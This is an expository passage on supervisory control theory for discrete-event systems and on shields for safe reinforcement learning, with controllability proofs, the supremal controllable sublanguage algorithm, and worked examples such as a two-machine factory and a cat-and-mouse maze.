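# Supervisory control of discrete-event systems and shields for reinforcement learning

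## What are supervisors and shields?

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering that studies systems whose behaviour is a sequence of separate events, such as a machine starting a job, a packet arriving or a valve opening. Its central object is the supervisor, which watches such a system and forbids some of its possible next events so that the system meets a specification. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham founded the theory in the 1980s. Shields came later, from computer science. A shield monitors a program that learns by trial and error, such as one that steers a drone, and blocks actions that could lead to harm. Engineers compute both supervisors and shields from a model of the system, and want them to interfere as little as possible.

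### Plants, events and languages

In control engineering, the plant is the system to be controlled. In classical control, the plant has continuous variables, such as temperature, and differential equations describe how they change. In a discrete-event system, as Ramadge and Wonham describe it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, the state jumps when an event occurs and stays constant between events, which may come at unpredictable moments. Their basic model includes the order of events but not their times.

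One of their examples is a machine with three states: idle, working and down. An idle machine can start a job. A working machine can finish the job and return to idle, or it can break down, and a repair then returns it to idle. A model like this, with finitely many states and a labelled transition for each possible event, is a finite automaton. It is a tuple $G=(X,x_0,X_m,E,\delta)$, where $X$ is the set of states, $x_0$ is the initial state, $X_m$ is the set of marked states and $E$ is the set of events. Marked states are those that count as a completed task, which for this machine is the idle state. The transition function $\delta$ gives the next state for a state and an event. It is undefined when the event can't occur in that state, such as finishing a job when the machine is idle.

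The plant generates events spontaneously, and the model does not specify which of the possible events comes next. A string is a finite sequence of events, and a language is a set of strings. A prefix of a string is any initial part of it, including the empty string $\varepsilon$ and the whole string. Each automaton has two languages. $\mathcal{L}(G)$ contains every string that the plant can generate from its initial state. It includes all prefixes of those strings, because the plant generates events one at a time. $\mathcal{L}_m(G)$ contains only the strings in $\mathcal{L}(G)$ that lead to a marked state. For the machine, "start, finish" belongs to both languages, but "start" alone belongs only to $\mathcal{L}(G)$.

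A plant is nonblocking if it can still reach a marked state from every state it can get into. It doesn't have to actually reach one, so a nonblocking plant may run forever without completing anything.

### The supervisor

Ramadge and Wonham divide the set of events $E$ into controllable events $E_c$ and uncontrollable events $E_{uc}$, so that $E=E_c\cup E_{uc}$. A supervisor can forbid a controllable event, such as the start of a job, but not an uncontrollable one. Their examples of uncontrollable events are a machine breakdown, the loss of a packet in a communication channel and an outside disturbance. The designer also supplies a specification, which is the set of allowed event sequences.

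Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, define a supervisor as a function

$$S: E^*\to 2^E \quad\text{with}\quad E_{uc}\subseteq S(\sigma)\ \text{for every } \sigma\in E^*.$$

Here $E^*$ is the set of all finite strings of events and $2^E$ is the set of all subsets of $E$. The supervisor takes the whole history $\sigma$ and returns the set of events that may come next, which always includes every uncontrollable event. The plant then produces one of the allowed events, that event is added to the history, and the supervisor returns a new set.

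A supervisor needs the whole history because the plant's current state may not contain enough information to enforce the specification. In an example from Ehlers and colleagues, a user presses a button on a coffee machine (event $c$). The machine can then grind ($g$) and brew ($b$) any number of times in any order, until it delivers the cup ($r$). The specification permits two recipes: one grinding step and two brewing steps, or two grinding steps and three brewing steps. The plant's state does not record how many steps have occurred, so the supervisor has to count them. The button is uncontrollable, so $c$ stays in every set of allowed events, although the machine ignores it while busy. After $c$, the supervisor allows $\{c,g\}$, because grinding must come before brewing. After $cg$, it allows $\{c,g,b\}$, since both recipes are still possible. If the machine grinds again, the set shrinks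 to $\{c,b\}$ until the third brewing step and then becomes $\{c,r\}$.

The supervisor never picks the recipe; it can forbid events but cannot force them. Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can take options away but cannot make things happen. Even when only one event remains possible, they say only that it will "presumably" occur, and they add that a plant in a marked state may stop. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) explain in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that the theory uses the word "supervisor" because "controller" conventionally means an agent that forces events. They also note that a designer can model forcing within the theory when a problem needs it.

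A supervisor cannot prevent uncontrollable events, which limits the specifications it can enforce. If the coffee machine had a grinder that nobody could switch off, no supervisor could prevent a third grinding step, and neither recipe would be enforceable. A specification is controllable if, whenever the plant has satisfied it so far, no uncontrollable event that the plant can produce next would violate it.

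A supervisor that forbids everything it can will often meet the specification but bring the plant to a standstill. Designers therefore look for a maximally permissive supervisor, which forbids only what it must to keep the plant within the specification.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists classify specifications by what it takes to violate them. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that a drone never collides with a building. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that the drone reaches its destination. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined liveness.

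An execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a property is a set of executions. For a safety property, every execution outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into the set. If the property is that a drone never crashes, a crash at step 40 violates it regardless of what happens afterwards. For a liveness property, every finite beginning has at least one continuation that is in the set. If the property is that the drone eventually arrives, a drone that has circled for an hour may still satisfy it. An observer can therefore never identify a moment at which an execution violated a liveness property.

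A requirement that something good happen becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* correctly classifies "The drone must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be undone. Many specifications combine safety and liveness requirements. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

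### Reactive synthesis

Computer science has its own tradition of computing controllers, called reactive synthesis. It automatically constructs a controller from a logical specification, such that the controller satisfies the specification whatever its environment does. Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957. Walukiewicz's *Synthesis with finite automata* presents a version in which a device reads an endless sequence of bits and must answer each bit with one of its own before it sees the next. Suppose the specification is "infinitely many 1s in the input if and only if finitely many 1s in the output". Anyone who knows the entire input can write down a correct output, but no device can always produce one step by step. An opponent can feed the device 0s until it answers with a 1, which it must eventually do to satisfy the specification, then feed it a single 1 and go back to 0s. Repeating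 this forever gives infinitely many 1s in both the input and the output, which violates the specification. The example also shows why researchers came to treat synthesis as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. A correct controller is a winning strategy for the system, and a specification is realizable if such a strategy exists. Büchi and Landweber (in 1969) and Rabin (in 1972) worked out the mathematics of Church's problem, and Ehlers and colleagues credit three groups of researchers in 1989 with the argument that the game is the right model for systems that constantly interact with their environment.

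The game for a safety property is called a safety game, which the system wins if it never enters a bad state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can stay safe, whatever the environment does. A car heading for a cliff leaves the winning region well before the edge, at the point where its brakes can no longer guarantee a stop in time.

### Learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves its behaviour through trial and error. The usual model of its environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states with an initial state, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $\mathcal{P}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, which depends only on the current state and action, and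 the agent receives a numerical reward $r_t$. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards.

The agent does not know the transition probabilities at the start, so it has to explore by trying actions to find out what they do. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone on a grid of cells, in a wind that sometimes pushes it off course. From one cell next to a building, the action "north" moves the drone to the intended cell with probability $p$ and into the building with probability $1-p$. An unaided agent learns of this risk by crashing. A penalty for crashes will make them rarer as training goes on, but it does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them,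 either during training or afterwards.

### Shields

A shield is a device that guarantees a learning agent's actions are safe, as long as its model of the environment is right. Engineers compute the shield from a specification and an abstraction, which is a simplified finite model that covers every behaviour of the real environment relevant to safety. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the address where a drone is delivering a parcel.

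*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A pre-shield ("preemptive" in the paper) gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield ("post-posed") checks the action the agent has chosen, passes it on to the environment if it is safe, and replaces it if it is unsafe.

The easiest way to attach a pre-shield is with an action mask, a list of forbidden actions to which the learning algorithm assigns zero probability. Several common algorithms have versions that accept a mask. A post-shield requires less of the agent and works even with a fixed policy, but it must choose a substitute when it blocks an action. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its actions and the shield take the highest-ranked safe one.

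### Two traditions

Ramadge and Wonham first set out supervisory control theory, the older of the two theories, in a 1982 report. Wonham and colleagues recall responses ranging from indifference to hostility. Computer scientists thought the use of automata was trivial, control engineers thought it was irrelevant, and one anonymous reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The third journal they tried accepted the paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). It describes the plant as a generator of a formal language and reduces the question of whether a supervisor exists to a search for the largest controllable language within the legal one.

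Shields appeared 28 years later in *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), as a way to protect hardware designs too complex to verify in full. At first they had nothing to do with learning. The paper's example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may contain elaborate routines for traffic flow, but the shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a phase before green passes from one road to the other. If the controller puts out two greens, the shield corrects the output in the same time step. It cannot halt the system or wait to see what comes next.

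Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents in a 2017 preprint. The conference version appeared in 2018, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* dates the first work on shielded learning to that year. Early applications were in computer games, and later ones were in robotics and autonomous driving.

A pre-shield gives the agent a set of permitted actions at each step, much as a supervisor gives the plant a set of permitted events. A gust of wind is much like an uncontrollable event. A post-shield is less like a supervisor, because it chooses an action itself. Are supervisors and shields the same device? And what does supervisory control theory imply about the specifications that no such device can enforce?

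## Which specifications can a supervisor enforce exactly?

A supervisor enforces a specification exactly if the supervised plant can produce every event sequence the specification permits and no others. Just keeping the plant within the specification is easier. Ehlers and colleagues point out that a designer can tell whether any supervisor can do this by testing only the one that always forbids every controllable event. Every other supervisor lets the plant do at least as much, so if this one fails, they all do. If it passes, however, the plant may do nothing useful. Exact enforcement rules out such overly restrictive supervisors, and Ramadge and Wonham found the condition under which it is possible.

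### The controllability condition

Let $K$ be the specification, a nonempty set of strings that the plant $G$ can generate, and let $\overline{K}$ be the set of all prefixes of strings in $K$. A string in $\overline{K}$ is a history that can still grow into a permitted sequence. Ramadge and Wonham call $K$ controllable if

$$\overline{K}E_{uc}\cap\mathcal{L}(G)\subseteq\overline{K}.$$

Here $\overline{K}E_{uc}$ is the set of strings formed by adding one uncontrollable event to a member of $\overline{K}$, that is, to a prefix of a permitted string. If the plant can generate such a string, that string must also be a prefix of a permitted one.

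The intersection with $\mathcal{L}(G)$ limits the condition to events that can happen. In Ramadge and Wonham's machine model, an idle machine can't break down, so a specification need not account for breakdowns of idle machines. Although the condition is written for a single uncontrollable event, it covers any number of them in a row, because if the history is still in $\overline{K}$ after the first event, the condition applies again to the second.

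If the supervisor can forbid every event, $E_{uc}$ is empty and every specification is controllable. If it can forbid none, the only controllable specifications are those with $\overline{K}=\mathcal{L}(G)$, which exclude none of the plant's histories.

Wonham and colleagues trace the idea to an earlier theory of linear systems, in which engineers looked for subspaces where feedback could keep the system's state. Supervisory control theory uses a language instead of a subspace.

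### The proof

Let $\mathcal{L}(S/G)$ be the set of strings that the plant can generate under the supervisor $S$. This set contains the empty string $\varepsilon$, and it contains a longer string $\sigma e$ if and only if it contains $\sigma$, the plant can generate $\sigma e$, and $e\in S(\sigma)$. The theorem is that a supervisor with $\mathcal{L}(S/G)=\overline{K}$ exists if and only if $K$ is controllable.

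Assume first that such a supervisor exists. Take any $\sigma\in\overline{K}$ and any uncontrollable event $u$ such that the plant can generate $\sigma u$. Since $\overline{K}=\mathcal{L}(S/G)$, the string $\sigma$ can occur under supervision. The supervisor has to allow $u$ next, because $S(\sigma)$ contains every uncontrollable event. So $\sigma u$ can also occur under supervision and is therefore in $\overline{K}$, as controllability requires.

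Now assume that $K$ is controllable. The supervisor to use is the obvious one:

$$S(\sigma)=E_{uc}\cup\{e\in E_c : \sigma e\in\overline{K}\}.$$

The supervisor allows a controllable event only if the resulting string is still a prefix of a permitted string. *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) describes the same supervisor by listing the controllable events to forbid.

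We prove $\mathcal{L}(S/G)=\overline{K}$ by induction on string length. Both sets contain $\varepsilon$. Suppose they agree on all strings of length $n$, and let $\sigma e$ be a string of length $n+1$.

- If $\sigma e\in\mathcal{L}(S/G)$, then $\sigma\in\mathcal{L}(S/G)$, so $\sigma\in\overline{K}$ by the induction hypothesis. If $e$ is uncontrollable, the controllability condition gives $\sigma e\in\overline{K}$. If $e$ is controllable, the supervisor allowed it only because $\sigma e\in\overline{K}$.
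- If $\sigma e\in\overline{K}$, then $\sigma\in\overline{K}$, so $\sigma\in\mathcal{L}(S/G)$ by the induction hypothesis. The plant can generate $\sigma e$, because $K\subseteq\mathcal{L}(G)$ and $\mathcal{L}(G)$ contains all its own prefixes. The supervisor allows $e$ whether it is controllable or not. So $\sigma e\in\mathcal{L}(S/G)$.

The proof uses the assumption that $K$ is nonempty only to handle the empty string. The empty set trivially satisfies the condition, but no supervisor can achieve it, because the plant has already generated $\varepsilon$ before any event occurs.

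The second half of the proof also shows how to build the supervisor. If a finite automaton describes $\overline{K}$, the designer can run it alongside the plant and forbid each controllable event for which the automaton has no transition from its current state. For a plant with $m$ states and a specification with $n$ states, Ramadge and Wonham give a running time of order $mn$ for checking the condition, since it is enough to look at pairs of states.

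### Completed tasks

So far the theorem concerns only which histories can occur. A designer usually also cares about which tasks the plant completes, that is, which strings lead to a marked state. A supervisor has no say in which states count as marked, so the tasks that the supervised plant can complete are

$$\mathcal{L}_m(S/G)=\mathcal{L}(S/G)\cap\mathcal{L}_m(G).$$

The aim is now a nonblocking supervisor with $\mathcal{L}_m(S/G)=K$, for a nonempty $K\subseteq\mathcal{L}_m(G)$. Ramadge and Wonham show that one exists if and only if $K$ is controllable and also satisfies

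$$K=\overline{K}\cap\mathcal{L}_m(G).$$

This second requirement is a closure condition. If a prefix of a permitted string already completes a task for the plant, the specification must permit that prefix too.

Ehlers and colleagues give a small example of a specification that no supervisor can enforce exactly. The plant can perform a controllable event $c$ at most twice, and it reaches a marked state each time, so $\mathcal{L}_m(G)=\{c,cc\}$. The specification is $K=\{cc\}$, which is controllable because every event is controllable. But the plant must pass through $c$ to reach $cc$, and $c$ already counts as a completed task, since no supervisor can unmark a state. If the supervisor disables the first $c$, the plant never completes a task, so the supervisor is blocking.

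To prove this, suppose first that a nonblocking supervisor completes exactly the tasks in $K$. Then every history under supervision is a prefix of a string in $K$, so $\mathcal{L}(S/G)=\overline{K}$. By the first theorem, $K$ is controllable, and the formula for $\mathcal{L}_m(S/G)$ becomes the closure condition. Conversely, if $K$ is controllable and satisfies the closure condition, then some supervisor achieves $\mathcal{L}(S/G)=\overline{K}$, and the closure condition gives $\mathcal{L}_m(S/G)=K$. This supervisor is nonblocking because every string in $\overline{K}$ extends to one in $K$.

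The closure condition rarely causes trouble in practice, because designers typically start with a set of safe strings that contains every prefix of each string, and intersect it with $\mathcal{L}_m(G)$. A specification built this way always satisfies the closure condition, but it may not be controllable.

### The small factory

The standard classroom example is a factory with two machines and a buffer between them, which Ramadge and Wonham used in their 1987 paper. Their machines can break down, but the simpler version described here leaves that out. Machine 1 takes a workpiece from an endless supply when it starts ($s_1$) and puts the part into the buffer when it finishes ($f_1$). The buffer has room for one part. Machine 2 takes the part out of the buffer when it starts ($s_2$) and later finishes ($f_2$). The supervisor can forbid either machine to start, but it cannot stop a running machine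 from finishing.

The plant consists of the two machines, each of which is idle or working. The specification is that machine 1 must not deliver into a full buffer and machine 2 must not take from an empty one, so $f_1$ and $s_2$ must alternate, starting with $f_1$. Tracking this requires two buffer states, "empty" and "full", so the combined model has $2\times2\times2=8$ states. The plant can reach all of them without violating the specification.

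| Machine 1 | Buffer | Machine 2 | Events the machines can produce | Events that break the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | empty | idle | $s_1, s_2$ | $s_2$ (underflow) |
| working | empty | idle | $f_1, s_2$ | $s_2$ (underflow) |
| idle | full | idle | $s_1, s_2$ | none |
| working | full | idle | $f_1, s_2$ | $f_1$ (overflow) |
| idle | empty | working | $s_1, f_2$ | none |
| working | empty | working | $f_1, f_2$ | none |
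| idle | full | working | $s_1, f_2$ | none |
| working | full | working | $f_1, f_2$ | $f_1$ (overflow) |

The supervisor can prevent underflow by disabling $s_2$, which is controllable, whenever the buffer is empty. But overflow occurs through $f_1$, which is uncontrollable. After $s_1f_1s_1$, the buffer is full and machine 1 is running again, but the buffer has not overflowed, so this string is in $\overline{K}$. The plant can then produce $f_1$, and $s_1f_1s_1f_1$ is not in $\overline{K}$. The specification is therefore not controllable, and no supervisor can enforce it exactly. The supervisor can keep $s_2$ enabled, but it can't force machine 2 to start and empty the buffer in time.

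A bigger buffer would not help. For any capacity $N$, machine 1 can fill the buffer and then start another part, which overflows the buffer when finished. The specification permits that last start but should not. In such cases, designers look for the largest part of the specification that a supervisor can enforce.

Villa and Zavatteri, in *Class Notes on Supervisory Control*, model the buffer in the factory with breakdowns in two ways. In the first model, the buffer is part of the plant, and machine 1 holds its workpiece and cannot finish while the buffer is full. The buffer therefore can't overflow, and the requirement "at most one piece" needs no supervisor. In the second model, the plant is only the two machines, and machine 1 can finish even when the buffer is full. The same requirement is then uncontrollable, and the sequence that violates it is again start, finish, start, finish. The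 right model depends on how the real machine behaves. If a designer uses the first model for a machine that behaves like the second, the resulting supervisor will let the buffer overflow.

### The coffee machine

The specification for the coffee machine from Ehlers and colleagues is controllable as long as the user's button is the only uncontrollable event. A supervisor can then enforce the two recipes exactly. Pressing the button counts as an event even while the machine is busy, so the specification has to permit presses throughout that time. A specification that listed only the grinding, brewing and delivery steps after an order would be uncontrollable because it would leave out these presses.

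The problem has no solution if grinding, brewing or delivery is uncontrollable. Brewing could begin before any beans are ground, or the machine could deliver an empty cup right after the order. The supervisor also cannot fall back on a smaller part of the specification, because the order is uncontrollable too. If it could lock the order button, it could at least prevent bad coffee by blocking every order.

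### Robots with a deadline

Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, apply the condition to learning agents. They believe their work is the first to connect the two fields. Their example has two robots on a grid. The first picks up a workpiece and delivers it to a buffer with room for one item, and the second takes it from there to a processing station. The second robot can break down and later return to service, and both events are uncontrollable. The specification requires that the first robot deliver only into an empty buffer, that the second pick up only from a full one, and that each robot deliver an item within five steps of picking it up.

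The specification allows the first robot to pick up an item while the buffer is still full, relying on the second robot to empty the buffer in time. If the second robot then breaks down, the first has nowhere to put its item, and whether it meets the deadline depends on a repair that the supervisor can't bring about. The clearest violation of the formula occurs when the second robot breaks down after the first has used four of its five steps, with the old item still in the buffer. Just before the breakdown, the string is in $\overline{K}$, because the second robot could still lift the old item out and the first could then deliver its own in time. The breakdown takes up the fifth step, so no continuation meets the deadline.

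Reinforcement learning usually folds breakdowns into the transition probabilities of the Markov decision process. Raman and colleagues argue that this is fine for an agent that only has to do well on average, but not when the safety specification depends on those events, because the probabilities hide the list of events that nobody can forbid, which the controllability condition needs. They propose checking the condition before training. If no policy can satisfy the constraints as written, an engineer then finds out from the model rather than from a failed training run.

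### What a better supervisor cannot change

The theorem covers every function from histories to sets of allowed events, however hard it is to compute. Ramadge and Wonham do not require the supervisor to be finite, so it may contain counters or queues that grow without limit. If a specification fails the test, then, more memory or computing power will not make it exactly enforceable.

Memory helps a supervisor only when it has to count, as with the coffee recipes. Cai's example is an office printer that its owner should repair after the first breakdown and sell after the second. A supervisor that remembers the history can enforce this by forbidding the sale after the first breakdown and the repair after the second. But no supervisor, however much it remembers, can enforce the specification that the printer never breaks down while it is working, because the breakdown is uncontrollable.

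Whether a supervisor can enforce a specification thus depends on the specification, the plant and the set of controllable events, and a designer can change the answer only by changing one of these. In the factory, the designer could change the plant by using a machine that holds its finished part until there is room. Changing which events are controllable can be just as simple. Cai describes a warehouse robot that must never enter the area where people work. The area has two entrances, and only one has a traffic light that the supervisor can turn red. The specification is uncontrollable because it permits the robot to go everywhere else, including right next to the unguarded entrance. Adding a traffic light at that entrance would make the same specification enforceable.

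## What is the most permissive supervisor, and how is it computed?

A designer who can't change the plant or the set of controllable events has to give up part of an uncontrollable specification. The factory's buffer rule contains many smaller specifications that are controllable. One permits only the empty string, so machine 1 never starts. Another lets the factory make a single part and then stop. The designer wants the one that gives up the least. Ramadge and Wonham showed that there is always a controllable specification that permits everything the other controllable ones permit, even when two of those each permit something useful that the other excludes.

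### Closure under union

Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be controllable, and take any history $\sigma\in\overline{K_1\cup K_2}$. Then $\sigma$ is a prefix of some string in $K_1$ or $K_2$. Suppose $\sigma\in\overline{K_1}$. If the plant can produce an uncontrollable event $u$ after $\sigma$, then $\sigma u\in\overline{K_1}$, because $K_1$ is controllable. So $\sigma u\in\overline{K_1\cup K_2}$, and the union is controllable. The same argument works for any number of sets, even infinitely many.

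Now take a specification $K$ and form the union of all its controllable parts:

$$K^{\uparrow}=\bigcup\{J\subseteq K : J \text{ is controllable}\}.$$

The empty set is controllable, so $K$ always has at least one controllable part. The union of all such parts, $K^{\uparrow}$, is also controllable, which makes it the largest controllable part of $K$. It is called the supremal controllable sublanguage of $K$. It may be empty, as it is for the coffee machine with a grinder that nobody can switch off.

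A nonblocking supervisor that completes exactly the tasks in $K^{\uparrow}$ exists only if $K^{\uparrow}$ also satisfies the closure condition, $K^{\uparrow}=\overline{K^{\uparrow}}\cap\mathcal{L}_m(G)$. If $K$ satisfies the closure condition, so does $K^{\uparrow}$. To prove this, let $J=\overline{K^{\uparrow}}\cap\mathcal{L}_m(G)$. Then $J$ is a subset of $\overline{K}\cap\mathcal{L}_m(G)=K$. It contains $K^{\uparrow}$ and has the same prefixes, so it is controllable. Since $K^{\uparrow}$ contains every controllable subset of $K$, $J=K^{\uparrow}$.

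Whenever $K^{\uparrow}$ is nonempty, some nonblocking supervisor achieves it. Such a supervisor is maximally permissive. No other nonblocking supervisor that respects $K$ can permit more, because the set of tasks the other supervisor completes is a controllable part of $K$ and therefore lies inside $K^{\uparrow}$.

### One best supervisor

Ehlers and colleagues prove the same result by merging supervisors instead of languages. The merged supervisor allows an event if at least one of the original supervisors allows it. If done carelessly, merging safe supervisors can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a plant can produce $c_1$ and then $c_2$, both controllable, and $c_2$ must never happen. A supervisor that always forbids $c_1$ and always allows $c_2$ is safe, because $c_2$ can't occur before $c_1$. Another that always allows $c_1$ and always forbids $c_2$ is also safe. The merged supervisor allows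 both events, so $c_2$ can happen.

The remedy is to make each supervisor forbid every controllable event after any history it would have prevented. The supervisor that forbids $c_1$ then also forbids $c_2$ once $c_1$ has occurred. Every history under the merged supervisor is then also a history under one of the originals. That history is therefore safe, and the merged supervisor still allows the events by which the original could complete the task. Merging all safe, nonblocking supervisors in this way gives the most permissive one.

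Two maximally permissive supervisors can differ without changing the plant's behavior, because one may allow an event that the plant can't produce at that moment while the other forbids it. Ehlers and colleagues make the maximally permissive supervisor unique by allowing all such events.

The existence of a most permissive supervisor depends on closure under union, which some natural requirements lack. Suppose a designer wants a supervisor that allows at most one controllable event at a time, so that it in effect directs the system. After the coffee machine's first grinding step, such a supervisor could allow only brewing, which leads to the weaker coffee, or only more grinding, which leads to the stronger. Either choice is acceptable, but allowing both would violate the requirement. Neither choice is more permissive than the other, so no most permissive supervisor exists. Ramadge and Wonham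 report that a best solution can also fail to exist when the model includes communication delays or simultaneous events. They note that the search is easier when a best solution exists, because the designer doesn't have to choose among many incomparable candidates.

The merger preserves nonblocking because nonblocking requires only that the plant can still complete its task. It may not preserve a requirement that the plant actually complete the task. Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt point out in *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes* that Büchi games, in which the system must reach certain states again and again, do not in general have a most permissive strategy.

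### The algorithm

The definition of $K^{\uparrow}$ is a union over a possibly infinite collection of languages, which nobody can compute directly. If finite automata describe the plant and the specification, there is a simpler way:

1. Combine the plant and the specification. A combined state is a pair, consisting of a plant state and a state of the specification's automaton. It is marked if both of its parts are marked.
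2. Remove every combined state in which the plant can produce an uncontrollable event that violates the specification or leads to a removed state.
3. Remove every combined state from which no path through the remaining states leads to a marked state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither removes anything.

If the initial state has been removed, no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists. Otherwise, the supervisor tracks the current combined state and forbids each controllable event that would violate the specification or lead to a removed state.

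This supervisor works because no uncontrollable event leads out of the remaining states, the supervisor forbids the controllable events that would lead out of them, and every remaining state has a path to a marked state.

The resulting supervisor is also maximally permissive. Suppose another safe, nonblocking supervisor lets the plant enter some states that the algorithm removes, and let x be one of the earliest removed among them. If step 2 removed x, an uncontrollable event leads from x to a violation or to a state removed before x. No supervisor can prevent that event, so this contradicts either the other supervisor's safety or the choice of x. If step 3 removed x, every path from x to a marked state involves a violation or a state removed before x. The other supervisor allows neither, so the plant cannot reach a marked state from x, which contradicts the assumption that this supervisor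 is nonblocking.

Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, describe the computation as a search for a fixed point, meaning a set that an operation leaves unchanged. The operation can be written as

$$\Omega(J)=\{s\in K : \sigma u\in\overline{J}\ \text{ whenever } \sigma \text{ is a prefix of } s,\ u\in E_{uc} \text{ and } \sigma u\in\mathcal{L}(G)\}.$$

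The operation $\Omega(J)$ keeps a string of $K$ only if, at every point along the string, every uncontrollable event that can occur leads to a history in $\overline{J}$. The computation starts with $K_0=K$ and repeats $K_{j+1}=\Omega(K_j)$. The sets can only shrink, but each one contains $K^{\uparrow}$, because every uncontrollable event along a string of $K^{\uparrow}$ leads to a history in $\overline{K^{\uparrow}}$, which is inside $\overline{K_j}$. If the sequence reaches a set with $\Omega(K_j)=K_j$, that set is controllable by the definition of $\Omega$. Since it also contains $K^{\uparrow}$, the largest controllable subset of $K$, it equals $K^{\uparrow}$. Wonham and Ramadge show that this happens after finitely many steps when finite automata describe the languages. The condition on uncontrollable events corresponds to step 2, and the bar over $J$ corresponds to step 3, because $\overline{J}$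 contains only histories that can be extended to a string of $J$.

### The factory

The factory with two machines and a one-part buffer has eight combined states. Suppose a state is marked when both machines are idle, whether or not a part is waiting in the buffer.

Step 2 removes the two states where machine 1 is working and the buffer is full, because $f_1$ would overflow the buffer there. The other six states lead directly to these two only through $s_1$, which is controllable, so step 2 removes nothing else. Each of the six can still reach a state with both machines idle, so step 3 removes nothing and the algorithm stops.

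| Machine 1 | Buffer | Machine 2 | Events that can still occur | The supervisor forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | empty | idle | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| working | empty | idle | $f_1$ | $s_2$ |
| idle | full | idle | $s_2$ | $s_1$ |
| idle | empty | working | $s_1, f_2$ | none |
| working | empty | working | $f_1, f_2$ | none |
| idle | full | working | $f_2$ | $s_1$ |

The supervisor's rule is: do not start machine 1 when the buffer is full, nor machine 2 when it is empty.

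A simpler device might look one event ahead and forbid only events that would themselves violate the specification. It would correctly stop machine 2 from starting when the buffer is empty. But it would let machine 1 start when the buffer is full, because starting doesn't put anything into the buffer. The next event, $f_1$, then overflows the buffer, and the device can't prevent $f_1$ once machine 1 has started.

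Looking two events ahead would be enough for this factory, but no fixed number is enough for every plant. Suppose machine 1 worked in ten stages, each ending with an uncontrollable event, and delivered its part at the end of the tenth. The overflow would then come ten events after the start. The same algorithm handles this case by removing the state before the delivery, then the one before that, and so on back to the start of machine 1, the last event the supervisor can forbid.

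Even the most permissive supervisor forbids some harmless behaviour. In the sequence $s_1f_1s_1s_2f_1$, machine 1 starts its second part while the first is still in the buffer, and machine 2 takes the first part out before machine 1 finishes. The specification permits this, but the supervisor forbids the second $s_1$ because it can't make machine 2 start. The factory loses some production time because machine 1 has to wait whenever a part is in the buffer.

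Villa and Zavatteri work through the version in which each machine can also break down, which has $3\times3\times2=18$ combined states. The algorithm removes the three states with machine 1 working and the buffer full. The three with machine 1 down and the buffer full then become unreachable, because machine 1 can break down only while it is working, so twelve states remain. The designer writes the rule that machine 1 may start only when the buffer is empty by hand in the first half of their notes, as one of the requirements, but in the second half the designer requires only that the buffer hold at most one piece, and the algorithm works out the rule.

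### Why the steps have to repeat

In the factory, one round was enough. Other systems may need more, because removing a state in step 2 can cut off another state's only path to a marked state, and removing a state in step 3 can leave an uncontrollable event that leads to the removed state.

In Ramadge and Wonham's maze example, a cat and a mouse move between five rooms, numbered 0 to 4, each through its own doors. The supervisor can close every door except one, which the cat can always use to move in either direction between rooms 1 and 3. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. They must never be in the same room, and they must always be able to get back to the only marked state, in which both are in their starting rooms.

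Five of the 25 combinations of rooms put both animals in the same room. Step 2 removes two more: the cat in room 1 with the mouse in room 3, and the cat in room 3 with the mouse in room 1. In both cases the cat can walk through the open door to the mouse.

Now consider the cat in room 0 and the mouse in room 3. The mouse's only exit leads to the cat, and the cat can go either to room 3, where the mouse is, or to room 1. Before step 2, the cat could go through room 1 to room 2, and the mouse could then get home through room 0. But from room 1 the cat might instead take the open door to room 3, so step 2 removed the combination with the cat in room 1 and the mouse in room 3. That leaves the animals stuck with the cat in room 0 and the mouse in room 3, so step 3 removes this combination and eight others. The animals can reach six of the remaining nine from their starting positions.

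Under the resulting rule, if the cat leaves room 2, the mouse stays locked in room 4 and the cat may go anywhere except room 4. If the mouse leaves room 4, the cat stays locked in room 2 and the mouse may visit only the rooms from which it can return to room 4.

In two of the nine combinations removed in step 3, the mouse is in room 2 and the cat can go back and forth between rooms 1 and 3 forever, but there is no safe way for both animals to get home. Step 3 therefore has to search for paths to a marked state in every round. The pseudocode in the appendix of Ehlers and colleagues does this search only at the beginning. After that, it removes a state only if an uncontrollable event leads from it to a removed state, or if all its successors have been removed. It would keep these two combinations, since each is a successor of the other. This does no harm in the maze, where the animals can't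 reach them from the start, but in another plant it could produce a blocking supervisor. The description in the main text of their paper does not have this flaw.

The pseudocode also never removes a marked state, which is a mistake if an uncontrollable event can take the plant from there into a dead end. Schmuck and colleagues give an example with ten states that includes such a marked state. They write the whole procedure as one formula:

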